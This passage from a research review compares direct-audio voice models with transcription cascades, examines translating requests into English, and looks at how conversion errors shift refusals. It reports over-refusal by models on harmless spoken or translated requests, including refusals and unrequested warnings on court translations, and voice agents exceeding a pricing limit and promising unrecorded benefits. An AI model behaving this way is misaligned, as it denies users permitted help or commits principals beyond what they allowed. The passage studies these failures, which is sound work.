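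The two studies differ in language, noise, task and model. Jung and Choi used recorded noises instead of babble, and small transcription errors may do more harm in Korean than in English. But language and noise type can't be the whole explanation. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) later tested English commands in babble. The direct-audio model, again Qwen2.5-Omni, mostly beat a cascade built on a language model of the same family and size.

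| Test | Direct-audio model, clean → 0 dB | Cascade, clean → 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Billa: sentiment, English, babble | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 90.4% → 80.2% | 88.4% → 85.8% |
| Jung and Choi: questions on a passage, Korean, recorded noises | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: F1 0.850 → 0.814 | F1 0.813 → 0.761 |
| Choi and colleagues: smart-home commands, English, babble | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: 99.3% → 65.8% | 98.3% → 60.2% |

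At 0 dB, the cascade lost 38 points on smart-home commands but less than 3 on sentiment. Short commands provide little context for correcting recognition errors, so the audio matters more for them.

The choice of model is probably the other main reason the results disagree. Both results in favour of direct audio come from Qwen2.5-Omni, which Billa did not test. Models also differed in *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), where Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal lost to a cascade on spoken questions in several languages, while almost all the commercial models beat it. That cascade used a different and fairly small language model, so better reasoning may explain some of the commercial models' lead. Billa's noise test has a similar weakness, because it used a general-purpose cascade instead of the matched ones. Running Qwen2.5-Omni and its matched cascade on Billa's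 tasks would settle much of the disagreement.

### From answers to actions

Choi and colleagues had each system turn spoken commands into structured instructions for a device to carry out. At 5 dB, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade produced an instruction to deactivate the feet, while the direct-audio model lowered the heat. Whisper also transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness" as "turn off this room privately", which led the cascade to switch off a privacy mode. The direct-audio model set the brightness to zero.

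The direct-audio model made a different kind of error with "I would like to hear some rap music". It correctly identified a request for music but gave the genre as "rock", while the cascade transcribed the request correctly and gave "rap". "Rock" is a silent error too, since a request for rock music is ordinary. In a cascade, a developer could at least compare the transcript with the action and see which stage had failed.

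This example seems to be part of a pattern in the scores. On a broad set of requests to a home assistant at 0 dB, the larger direct-audio model identified what the user wanted done in 33.3% of cases, compared with 26.1% for the cascade. On details such as names and dates, its F1 was only 22.4 out of 100, compared with 20.7 for the cascade, and the smaller direct-audio model was no better than its cascade in noise. Direct audio seems to help more with identifying the kind of action than with getting the details exactly right.

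Cascades did better in an earlier and larger test of tool use. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested three direct-audio models and three cascades on more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Each system had to choose a software tool and fill in the details the tool needed. On the details, the cascades averaged 56–61% in English and 35–39% in the Indian languages. KimiAudio, the best direct-audio model, averaged 58% and 28%.

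These results reflect differences between the language models more than the effect of the transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni usually understood the English requests well enough to choose the right tool, which it did for 83% of them, but it wrote fewer than 2% of its calls in the required format. The same model did well after Choi and colleagues trained it on written examples of the output they wanted. The cascades in *VoiceAgentBench* also had larger language models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters against 7 billion for the direct-audio models, and some of these larger models had been trained to use tools. KimiAudio slightly beat the cascade closest to it in size on the English average.

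Transcripts did cause large losses in the Indian languages other than Hindi. When Jain and colleagues replaced Whisper's transcripts with the correct text, accuracy on the details rose by 24.1 to 38.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of over 50% in every case. With the language model Gemma3 27B, for instance, accuracy on requests for a single tool rose from 41.2% to 79.6%. It reached 63.2% with transcripts from a recogniser built for Indian languages, so part of the loss came from using Whisper on languages it handles poorly.

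Taking in the audio directly didn't avoid that loss in general, as KimiAudio's 28% shows. It did help in Malayalam, where Whisper's transcripts led to some of the lowest scores. KimiAudio filled in the details correctly for 40.5% of single-tool requests there, compared with 35.1% for the best cascade, even though that cascade had a much larger language model.

### Commercial voice models in late 2026

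Most of the models above are from 2024 or 2025, and newer commercial ones do better against cascades. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice systems on simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. The caller made two to four requests, and a call counted as complete only if the system got everything right. Direct-audio models took the top four places. Grok Voice completed 44.7% of calls, Gemini 3.8 Live 40.1%, GPT-Live 1 39.2% and OpenAI's Realtime 2.1 37.9%.

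The systems did not all use the same language model, so we can't tell from the ranking how much direct audio contributed. Six of the other systems used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and completed between 17.3% and 36.4% of calls. The best of them was almost level with Realtime 2.1, so the parts around the language model make a big difference.

A television in the background cut completion across all the systems from 38.7% to 8.6%, while street noise did no harm. Some systems treated the broadcast as part of what the caller was saying and answered it. They were taking words from someone who wasn't their principal, which is a different problem from mishearing a word. Grok Voice and GPT-Live performed best. Meyer and colleagues had noise reduction switched off for some of the systems, which may have made the overall result worse.

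Voice agents still have difficulty getting exact details right, even in short calls. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested them on collecting items such as names, email addresses and reference codes from a simulated caller who spelled them out on request. The systems tested were GPT-Realtime-2 at two reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice. Depending on the system, 14–41% of the 200 tasks succeeded under all three sound conditions (normal, noisy and with interruptions). A similar agent that received text completed all 200.

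The results varied with the kind of detail. Dates came out right under all three conditions 60% of the time, and medication names less than 2% of the time. Human reviewers examined 81 of the agents' failures and attributed 42 to transcription, although none of these systems had a separate recogniser. Ray and Barres did not include a cascade, which might have done even worse.

In a comparison published in November, direct audio did better on numbers. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, had three voice agents negotiate freight prices for a shipper. A program playing the haulier gave each agent the same recorded lines. The error rate on sums of money was 2.9% for GPT-Live, which takes in audio directly, and about 13% for the two cascades, which used the Nova-3 recogniser that had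 done poorly on the Hindi forms.

In one line, the haulier corrects himself: "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." The cascades' transcripts usually lost the "five hundred". Among the replies that showed which figure the agent had understood, 11 of the cascades' 12 had 18,000 and all seven of GPT-Live's had 18,500. This is one sentence from one speaker, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a correction like this is hard for a cascade because the shortened transcript still contains a plausible price.

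Transcripts can also lose timing. In one call, a cascade had only begun to say that it could raise its offer when the haulier's "Ok" played over it. The text history contained the cascade's full message, which ended by asking whether they had a deal, so the "Ok" looked like an acceptance. The cascade recorded an agreement at 16,500 pesos, although the haulier had asked for 18,000. An "ok" spoken over the agent led to an agreement in 5 of the cascades' 30 calls and in none of GPT-Live's 15.

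GPT-Live still depends on a transcript to use tools, because it hands the job to GPT-4.1 mini, which reads a text version of the conversation. GPT-Live can keep talking while it waits for the result. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above the shipper's limit of 21,000, after the pricing tool had rejected the amounts it tried. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that in 61 of 77 calls GPT-Live promised the haulier at least one extra benefit that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the two cascades.

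## Translating a request into English first

Many voice services transcribe a spoken request and translate it into English before a model answers it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farming advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that mostly work this way. In its example, a farmer phones from Embu County and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. A speech recogniser transcribes her question and a translation program puts it into English. A language model answers in English, using a weather forecast and passages from a library of farming advice. The program then translates the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it to her 5–8 seconds after she asked. She never sees the English question, so she can't check that it matches what she asked.

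### Why builders translate

Systems translate requests into English first mainly because many models learned mostly from English. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, note that other languages made up only 7% of the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023) found that models consistently did better when they translated a question into English themselves and answered the translation than when they answered the original directly. The models had no outside help, so they must have understood the questions well enough to translate them but made poorer use of them in the original language. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a farm assistant that combines chat with soil sensors and translates every question into English because, according to the paper, reasoning is more reliable in English.

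A single English system is also easier to run because the builder can write one set of instructions, keep one library, test one model, and add a language by adding a translator. The five farming services mostly work out answers in English, although one team also built a version that could search Swahili farming material directly.

By 2024 the advantage of translating requests into English was already shrinking. According to Mondshine and colleagues, Intrator and colleagues found that year that direct prompting (giving the model the request in its original language) beat pre-translation on tasks such as question answering. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) also concluded that advanced models reason better in the original language when that language has plenty of training text.

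### How "ASHA" became "hope"

India has nearly a million community health workers called Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) built a WhatsApp assistant that answers their questions from government handbooks. The translation program rendered the job title as "hope", because *asha* is also the Hindi word for hope and Hindi script has no capital letters to mark the title.

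Suppose a health worker asks in Hindi what an ASHA should do when a newborn has a fever. "Asha" is also the Hindi word for hope, so in English the question can become what hope should do, and the assistant then searches its handbooks for the wrong thing. When this mistranslation happened in practice, ASHABot replied "I don't know".

In a 2024 pilot, test users asked 374 questions and got "I don't know" 75 times. Ramjee and colleagues attribute these replies mainly to translation and transcription errors, but don't say how many came from each. Only 9 answers were inaccurate. "I don't know" is a fairly safe way to fail, because the user can see that something went wrong and ask again.

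Ramjee and colleagues then compared three versions of the input. The assistant gave 32 "I don't know" replies when it received the Hindi question, 35 with the English translation and 32 with both. These differences are too small to show that one version is better, but the researchers decided to send both. That is a sensible choice because the model can use the English and still pick up the Hindi word's other meaning.

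When ASHABot answered a spoken question with "I don't know", it also showed the user its transcript of the question. A health worker could then notice, for example, that it had transcribed "Antara", an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna".

### Translating only part of the prompt

A builder doesn't have to translate everything. Mondshine and colleagues divide a prompt into four parts:

- the instruction, which explains the task
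- the context, which is the material the model has to work on
- examples of finished answers
- the output, meaning the language the model should reply in.

Each of the prompt's four parts can be in English or the original language, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Prompts without examples add 2³ = 8, for a total of 24.

The context matters most for the user's intent because it usually includes the user's own words. Instructions and examples are often fixed text that the builder can translate once and have a person check. Asking for output in English adds another translation step if the user needs the answer in another language.

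Mondshine and colleagues tested these combinations in 35 languages, with about 11 languages for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, finding names in a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and summarising news. With GPT-3.5, the best combination beat a fully translated prompt in 92% of languages and an untranslated one in 90%. The gains were largest in languages with little training text. On questions in Malayalam, the best combination had an F1 of 0.49, compared with about 0.24 for the untranslated prompt and 0.07 for the fully translated one.

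These percentages overstate what a builder could expect. Mondshine and colleagues picked the best of the 24 combinations for each language after seeing the scores. The 24 include the fully translated and untranslated prompts, so the best one could not score lower than either. The very low Malayalam score for full translation may also be partly due to the scoring, which compares the model's words with an answer taken from the Malayalam passage. An English answer first had to be translated back into Malayalam, which could change its wording.

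Keeping the context in the original language correlated with higher scores on answering questions (an average correlation of 0.33) and finding names (0.32), but barely correlated with scores on the other two tasks (0.05). This makes sense because the first two tasks require the model to copy its answer from the text, and translation may change the words it has to copy. For summaries in languages with little training text, asking for English and translating the result back worked better.

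The best choice also depends on the model. In *How and Where to Translate?*, Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had five small models sort 6,000 French and 6,000 Hindi requests by what the user wanted. They left each request in its original language and varied only the language of the text around it. With Hindi requests, Mistral-Nemo got 45.4% right when the surrounding text was in English, but about 30% when it was all in Hindi. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.5% to about 43% when the task description and rules were in Hindi and the list of possible answers stayed in English. Because this approach leaves the user's words unchanged, the builder can do all the translation in advance.

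### Questions that depend on where the user is

Translating a question into English can make a model less likely to answer it correctly, even if the translation is accurate. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions, written in 14 languages, about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. The questions require local knowledge, such as which flowers suit a particular festival. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.48% correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English translation.

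Lin and colleagues suggest that the original language carries cultural context that translation weakens. This is especially likely for their questions, because they asked writers to leave out explicit hints that would let a model answer without local knowledge. A question in Japanese probably comes from someone in Japan, and translating it into English removes that clue. The model may also have found different web pages when the question was in English. Adding the user's country to the translation might recover some of the loss, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

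One Telugu quiz question in *VākQA* asks for "our country's first satellite". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Aryabhata", India's first satellite, when asked in Telugu, but "Sputnik", the first satellite of any country, when asked in English. A person had translated "our country" correctly, but the model had used the Telugu language itself as evidence that the speaker was Indian, and the English version lacked that evidence.

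Most questions in that test don't depend on such evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini's answers averaged 3.63 for the Telugu text and 3.52 for the human translations. English made the answer worse for 18.8% of questions and better for 16.5%. Machine translation lowered scores more, especially on questions about culture, where the average fell from 3.76 to 2.42 with one of the two translation programs. Gemini answered some science questions better in English. It said the study of soil was called "geology" when asked in Telugu, but correctly answered "pedology" when asked in English.

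Tests that favour translation often use questions originally written in English. All the datasets in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* came from human translation, and the paper warns that this may distort the results. If someone writes a question in English and a translator puts it into Swahili, translating it back should recover most of the original. The question is also unlikely to depend on the reader being in Kenya. Real users write from their own situation, so results from *CulturALL* and *VākQA* are probably a better guide to what translation does to their requests.

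### Learning when to translate

Two methods from 2026 choose between the original and the translation for each question. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, trained a model to call a translator only when it needs one. For each training question, they had the model write four answers from the original and four with an English translation. They counted translation as useful if it led to at least two more correct answers.

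The model first learned from examples of successful answers, some with translation and some without. It then practised on new questions and received a reward for each answer:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a useful translation | 1.1 |
| Correct, without translation | 1.0 |
| Correct, with an unnecessary translation | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0 |

Training the small model Qwen3-4B to choose when to call a translator raised its score on maths and science questions in ten languages from 44.93% to 54.39%, while translating only 20.3% of them. Translating every question gave 55.39% but cost about twice as much to run. The trained model seldom called the translator for languages it knew well. It was also selective within a single language. In Yoruba, it called the translator for 61.3% of the questions that the original model could solve only with a translation, and for 22.8% of those the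 original model could solve without one.

The gains in some languages are probably inflated. On easy maths questions, accuracy rose from 8.0% to 87.2% in Zulu and from 8.5% to 56.3% in Yoruba. But Kang and Kim had used GPT-4.1 to translate these questions from English, and the model then called GPT-4.1 to translate them back. Questions from Zulu speakers would be harder to translate.

In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) have the model answer both the original question and its translation, then use a small classifier to pick between the two answers. They trained the classifier on questions where exactly one of the answers was correct, using features such as how many words the answers share. On general knowledge questions in ten languages, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72.5% without translation, 81.7% with translation every time and 82.3% with the classifier. A perfect choice between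 the two answers would have scored 88.3%, so the classifier achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain over always translating. The system also has to generate both answers for every question.

Translation helped most in languages with little training text. In Yoruba, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 61.6%, while in Chinese it fell slightly, from 86.4% to 86.0%. The Korean result, 36.1% without translation and 84.8% with it, looks wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little Korean, but it scored 79.9% in Bengali and 72.0% in Sinhala, so a fault in the test seems more likely. Without Korean, the average gain from translating everything falls from about 9 percentage points to 5.

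Asking the model whether it needs a translation works less well. When Kang and Kim translated only the questions that Qwen3-4B reported not understanding, the model scored 46.96%. In a test by Wu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.8% when it chose whether to translate, compared with 84.0% for always translating.

One reason may be that models don't always act on uncertainty in their own reasoning. Kang and Kim give the example of a Swahili maths problem in which a family adopts 7 kittens, one of its cats has three times as many kittens as the family adopted, and another has 12. The reasoning of the model gpt-oss-20b included repeated questions about what the Swahili meant. The model then tripled 12 instead of 7 and answered 55 without mentioning any uncertainty. The correct answer is 40.

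Both methods learn from whether the final answer is right, mostly on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, so they have little opportunity to learn that a phrase like "our country" needs the original language. Wu and colleagues note that they lacked suitable data to test cultural effects. Giving the model the original along with any translation would be safer for a service that handles local questions.

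### Errors from two steps in a row

When a service transcribes a question and then translates it, the translator works from a transcript that includes the recogniser's mistakes. *VākQA* measures the effect of each step separately. The figures below are for the better of its two recognisers and the better of its two translation programs. Gemini graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
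|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 | 2.55 | 1.41 |
| Correct text, translated into English | 3.05 | 2.67 | 2.21 |
| Telugu transcript | 3.40 | 2.34 | not tested |
| Transcript, translated into English | 2.80 | 2.45 | 1.96 |

For Gemini, recognition alone lowers the score by 0.23 and translation alone by 0.58. Together they lower it by 0.83, so the losses roughly add up. Translation helps Llama, even when the recogniser has already made errors, and helps Gemma a little. Translating first can therefore help a small model but hurt a strong one, so a service that adopted it for an older model should test it again when it changes models.

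Translation can also make a recognition error harder to repair. In the ringworm question, where the answer changed from "fungus" to "heat", the recogniser turned *tāmara* into *sāmar*. The transcript meant something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?" A Telugu speaker might still guess the original from the sound, as GPT-5.1 did with the missing Frisian word. An English translation of the transcript would remove that clue, because "Samar" and "hunting" sound nothing like "ringworm".

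### What happens to farmers' questions

Studies of real services have so far measured recognition errors better than translation errors. Collis and colleagues report that more than 800 farmers were highly satisfied with the five advice services, but this is weak evidence that the services understood the questions, because a farmer may be happy with a fluent answer without knowing that it was based on a different question from the one they asked.

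One of the five services, FarmerChat, comes from the non-profit Digital Green and has answered millions of questions. In *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) examined recordings that farmers in India had made on their phones. The most common error they list, which occurred 335 times, replaced *davā* (medicine or pesticide) with *dāvā* (a claim). "Fertiliser" became "food" 194 times, and "seed" became "in between" 153 times. All of these are real Hindi words, so a spelling check would not catch these errors.

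A language model compared one speech recogniser's transcripts with human ones to check whether the recogniser had preserved the farmer's point. It judged the point completely lost in 6% of recordings with little noise and 10% of those with a lot, and partly lost in another 11–12%. These losses occur before any translation. FarmerChat treats each transcript as if the farmer had typed it, and doesn't warn the answering model when a transcript is wrong.

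Results also vary widely between languages. Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, tested ten recognisers on 10,934 recordings from the service. The lowest word error rate was 16.2% in Hindi, 33.2% in Telugu and 35.1% in Odia. Google's recogniser was best in Hindi and Telugu, but its error rate in Odia was 70.7%. A builder who chose it based on the Hindi results would give Odia speakers much less accurate transcripts.

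Some of the errors come from other people's speech. About one recording in five has more than one speaker, often because a relative or an adviser is helping the farmer use the app. In one, the helper asks "brother, which question are you going to ask" before the farmer asks about pests in mustard. Singh and colleagues built a system that picks out the farmer's voice, mainly by choosing the loudest speaker, before the recogniser transcribes it. This and some smaller changes cut the word error rates of three cloud recognisers by 16–23% in relative terms, and by 32–42% on recordings with several speakers.

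The system also corrects garbled farming terms, but it deliberately doesn't change *dāvā* to *davā*, because a farmer might really be asking about a claim and the correction rules can't use the rest of the sentence to tell which word was meant. Singh and colleagues have designed, but not yet tested, a step that would tell the answering model which farming words are in doubt so that it could ask the farmer about them.

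## Refusals of requests that were spoken, translated or reworded

A conversion error can also change whether a model helps. In one medical dictation, "oxiconazole" (an antifungal) became "oxycontin" (an opioid). If the same error occurred when a patient asked a voice assistant how to buy oxiconazole without a prescription, the model would receive a request to buy opioids without a prescription. It would probably refuse, which is correct given the text it received, and the patient would get no help with the antifungal.

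### Intent and appearance

A person's intent can be harmless or harmful, and so can the appearance of the received text, which gives four cases:

| | Text looks harmless | Text looks harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent is harmless** | Appropriate help | Over-refusal |
| **Intent is harmful** | Unintended help | Appropriate refusal |

The patient's case is an over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. Conversion can also lead a model to help when it otherwise would not. If someone asks how to reset the password on a neighbour's email account and the recogniser drops "neighbour's", the model receives an ordinary question and answers it.

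A conversion step can move a request to the other column, but the request stays in the same row because the person's intent hasn't changed. The model can judge the request only by the text and its context.

If harmful requests are rare, even a few conversion errors can account for a large share of the requests that look harmful. Suppose 10 of 10,000 spoken requests are harmful, and the recogniser makes 1 in 2,000 of the harmless ones look harmful. That adds about 5 harmless requests to the 10 harmful ones, so about a third of the requests that look harmful are harmless.

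### Harmful words with a harmless background

Losing the context can lead a model to refuse a harmless request, just as changing a word can. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spoken requests that sound harmful alone but are shown to be harmless by the background sound. An example would be a boxing trainer asking how to knock someone out, with a bell and a crowd in the background.

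Yang and colleagues wrote scripts for 50 scenes from farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports. They generated videos of the scenes with Sora-2 and kept only the soundtracks. Google's Gemini 3 described each scene in writing and suggested harmful-sounding requests for it, which the researchers reviewed. Four language models then voted on whether each request was harmless, given the description. A synthetic voice read ten requests for each scene, making 500 recordings. Versions with a different vocal gender, emotion or speed brought the total to 3,000.

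Three people checked 50 of the recordings. They judged 92% of the requests harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it.

The twelve direct-audio models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the 500 main recordings, and 37% on average. GPT-Audio refused 59% of the requests in emergency scenes, where a refusal could be especially harmful.

To see whether the background made any difference, we need to know how often each model refused the same speech without it. Yang and colleagues combine the two rates in a balance score:

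balance = 2 × T × (1 − R) / (T + 1 − R)

Here R is the refusal rate with the background and T is the rate for the speech alone. Solving for T gives:

| Model | Refused, speech alone | Refused, with background |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 26% | 20% |

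The background made almost no difference to GPT-Audio's overall rate. GPT-Audio-Mini over-refused less than most, but mainly because it seldom refused anything. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio changed the most. They may have made good use of the scene, or the background may have kept them from making out the words. Yang and colleagues did not check whether each model had understood the request. They also counted statements of inability, such as "I don't have access", as refusals, so some refusals may have had nothing to do with harm.

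In a cascade, the model would receive only the transcribed words and not the background sounds, so refusing would usually be reasonable. When Yang and colleagues added the written description of the background to the audio, the average refusal rate fell for every model. This suggests that a recogniser should note relevant sounds, for example by adding "[bell, cheering crowd]" to the transcript. Yang and colleagues did not test a transcript and description without the audio, although the four models that voted on the requests had worked from text of this kind.

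Another remedy was to have the model describe the background and work out the likely intent before answering. This cut refusals from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio and from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3. But Yang and colleagues asked the model whether the setting made the request "clearly benign", wording that suggests the answer, and they don't report how the instruction affected refusals of harmful speech. They also tried adjusting the models' internal activations, which reduced over-refusal but also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

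These rates come from requests that the researchers chose because they sound harmful. Refusals of ordinary questions are much rarer. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, with the highest rates in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%). Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

A speaker's voice can also reveal that an innocent-looking request is unsafe to answer. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models with questions spoken in a child's voice, such as "How do I use a power drill to make holes in the wall?" The child means no harm but could be injured following plain instructions, and a transcript doesn't show the speaker's age. GPT-4o-Audio received the audio but answered directly every time. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's age into account in 39.5% of its answers. When the researchers added "The speaker is a child"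 to the text, the most cautious of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

Kimi-Audio directly answered only a third of the child's questions, but almost all its other outputs were broken, off-topic or too generic to count as a response to the child. So a low rate of unsafe help isn't necessarily a sign of caution.

### Turning an instruction into a question

A rewriting program can change whether a model refuses a request, even if it keeps the topic and every detail. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested eight models on requests for help with research misconduct, such as hiding facts that readers of a paper need. They had another model reword instructions as questions about whether the requested act is acceptable. Over 32 requests, this raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%.

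However, the scoring explains part of that increase. A language model classified each response as a refusal or as meaningful help with misconduct. If someone asks "Is it acceptable to leave this out?" and the model being tested replies "No, that would mislead readers", it has fully answered the question, but the classifier would probably count the reply as a refusal because it gives no help with misconduct. Meguimtsop and Acuna point out that under the new wording, users ask the model to evaluate an action rather than perform it. The 88% therefore measures how often models disapproved of the action or declined to discuss it, not how often they would refuse to carry it out.

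Another of their results supports this reading. When asked directly whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, the models correctly identified 92% of the misconduct requests, but they refused only 58% when asked to do the work. The 88% is much closer to the rate at which models recognise misconduct than to the rate at which they refuse it.

This also matters for people with legitimate requests. The models refused only 2% of legitimate research requests, but wrongly called about a quarter of them misconduct when asked to judge them. If a rewriting program turned "Shorten my methods section" into "Is it acceptable to shorten my methods section?", it would change the intent even though both sentences are about the same action, and the user might get a warning instead of a shorter text.

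Adding details had a smaller effect. Refusals rose from 49% to 65% when the rewritten request included the facts the user wanted to hide, and from 55% to 63% when it included the user's motive. A summary that happened to leave out such facts might therefore make a model more likely to help with a request it would otherwise refuse, although Meguimtsop and Acuna did not test this.

### When the converter refuses

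The program that converts a request can itself refuse. In the misconduct study, the rewriting model declined to rewrite 40 of the 200 requests. This also happens with legitimate work. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries, including for criminal cases that describe violence and sexual abuse. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five models similar to the court's on 100 especially disturbing passages from its rulings.

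Llama 3.3 refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries. It refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German. Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it added a warning or comment to 26.5% of its translations. Qwen3 did neither. The rates would be lower on ordinary rulings, but the differences show that the choice of model and output language can determine whether a request is refused or the output contains added comments.

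If a translation model adds a warning to its output, the next model receives the warning as part of the text, which may make a legitimate request look suspicious. If the translation model refuses, the next model may receive "I cannot translate this" as though the user had written it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual safety filter, checks for these refusals by comparing each translation with 16 stock refusal phrases. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that a single sentence saying the work was for the court halved Llama 3.3's refusal rate on the prompts they tested.

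### Language, bad translation or poor understanding

When a model refuses a translated request more often than the original, the cause may be the language or a mistake in the translation. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tried to separate these causes. They tested 24 models on 768 requests, most of which would give someone power or take it away, such as asking for help to win an important post. AI translators put the English requests into seven other languages. A separate AI verifier checked every translation for changes of meaning, added reasons or conditions, and unnatural wording, then approved or corrected it.

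No person checked the translations, and the verifiers were not equally strict. One corrected 130 of the 288 Swahili translations it checked, while another corrected 25 of its 288. The requests alone can't explain so large a difference. Verifiers may also be unreliable in languages that models know poorly. In a small test for *HaloGuard 1.0*, an AI verifier rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review and an automatic check had found accurate.

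In *PowerBench*, refusal rates averaged over the models differed by at most 5 percentage points between languages. Individual models' rates varied much more than expected by chance, but the languages with more refusals differed from model to model. Every model received the same translations, so a bad Hindi translation, for instance, should have shifted many models' refusal rates in the same direction. The lack of a shared pattern suggests that most of the variation came from the models rather than the translations, although the same awkward phrase may affect two models differently.

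Even with a perfect translation, a change in refusals may reflect how well the model understood the request rather than how willing it was to help. Martorell and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it failed to engage with the request, and they note that some refusals in languages with little training data may be due to limited ability. Poor understanding can also lower the refusal rate, because the model may answer a harmful request that it doesn't recognise as harmful.

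Suppose a model refuses 60% of the harmful requests it understands and 10% of those it doesn't. If it understands every request in English but only 70% in another language, its refusal rate falls from 60% in English to 45% in the other language (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). The rate is lower only because the model understands fewer requests, and many of its answers in the other language may be useless.

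Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, asked a model in a separate step what each request was asking for, then looked again at refusals among the requests it had understood. They also scored harmful help separately from refusals. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, measure both comprehension and safety for spoken requests. A builder can similarly ask a model to restate harmless requests and check whether it refused the ones it understood.

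### Refuse, ask or answer the harmless reading

A model that receives harmful wording can refuse, ask what the user meant, or answer a harmless reading of the text. The best choice depends on how likely a conversion error is and how much harm a wrong guess could do.

Answering the harmless reading works well when the error is obvious. If the transcript is "How do I get rid of the aunts in my kitchen?", the user almost certainly said "ants". The risk is also low, because advice about ant traps would be little use to someone who wanted to harm a relative. The model should state its assumption, for example by starting with "I'm assuming you mean ants". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that models sometimes reinterpret a request as a harmless one without telling the user. That could hide a conversion error, because the user would get an odd answer with no explanation.

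Asking makes more sense in the oxycontin case, because the error is silent and the model has little reason to guess that the patient meant an antifungal. A question such as "Do you mean oxycontin, the opioid painkiller?" lets the patient correct the error. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, users also wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing. One user was talking about how alcohol affects people as they age when the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice.

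The evidence on whether asking makes models safer is less encouraging. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. They used two quantities from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

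H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it is more inclined to refuse either kind.

The instructions mostly changed c. Telling models to clarify unclear requests gave an average d′ of 2.28, compared with 2.46 for telling them to answer directly when safe. But the scoring penalizes asking, because any response to an unsafe request other than a refusal counts as a miss, even a question that gives no help. The test also ended after one response, so the models never received answers to their questions, and the results can't show whether asking would help uncover a conversion error. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that other tests often count clarifying questions as refusals,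 which makes models that ask them look overcautious.

Instructing the models to assess the request first can improve both d′ and c. In the misconduct study, this instruction raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 87% and refusals of legitimate ones from 2% to 6%. By the formulas above, d′ rose from about 2.3 to 2.7 and c fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, so the models became somewhat better at telling the requests apart and much more willing to refuse. In a voice service, that greater willingness could lead to more refusals of harmless requests that the recogniser got wrong.

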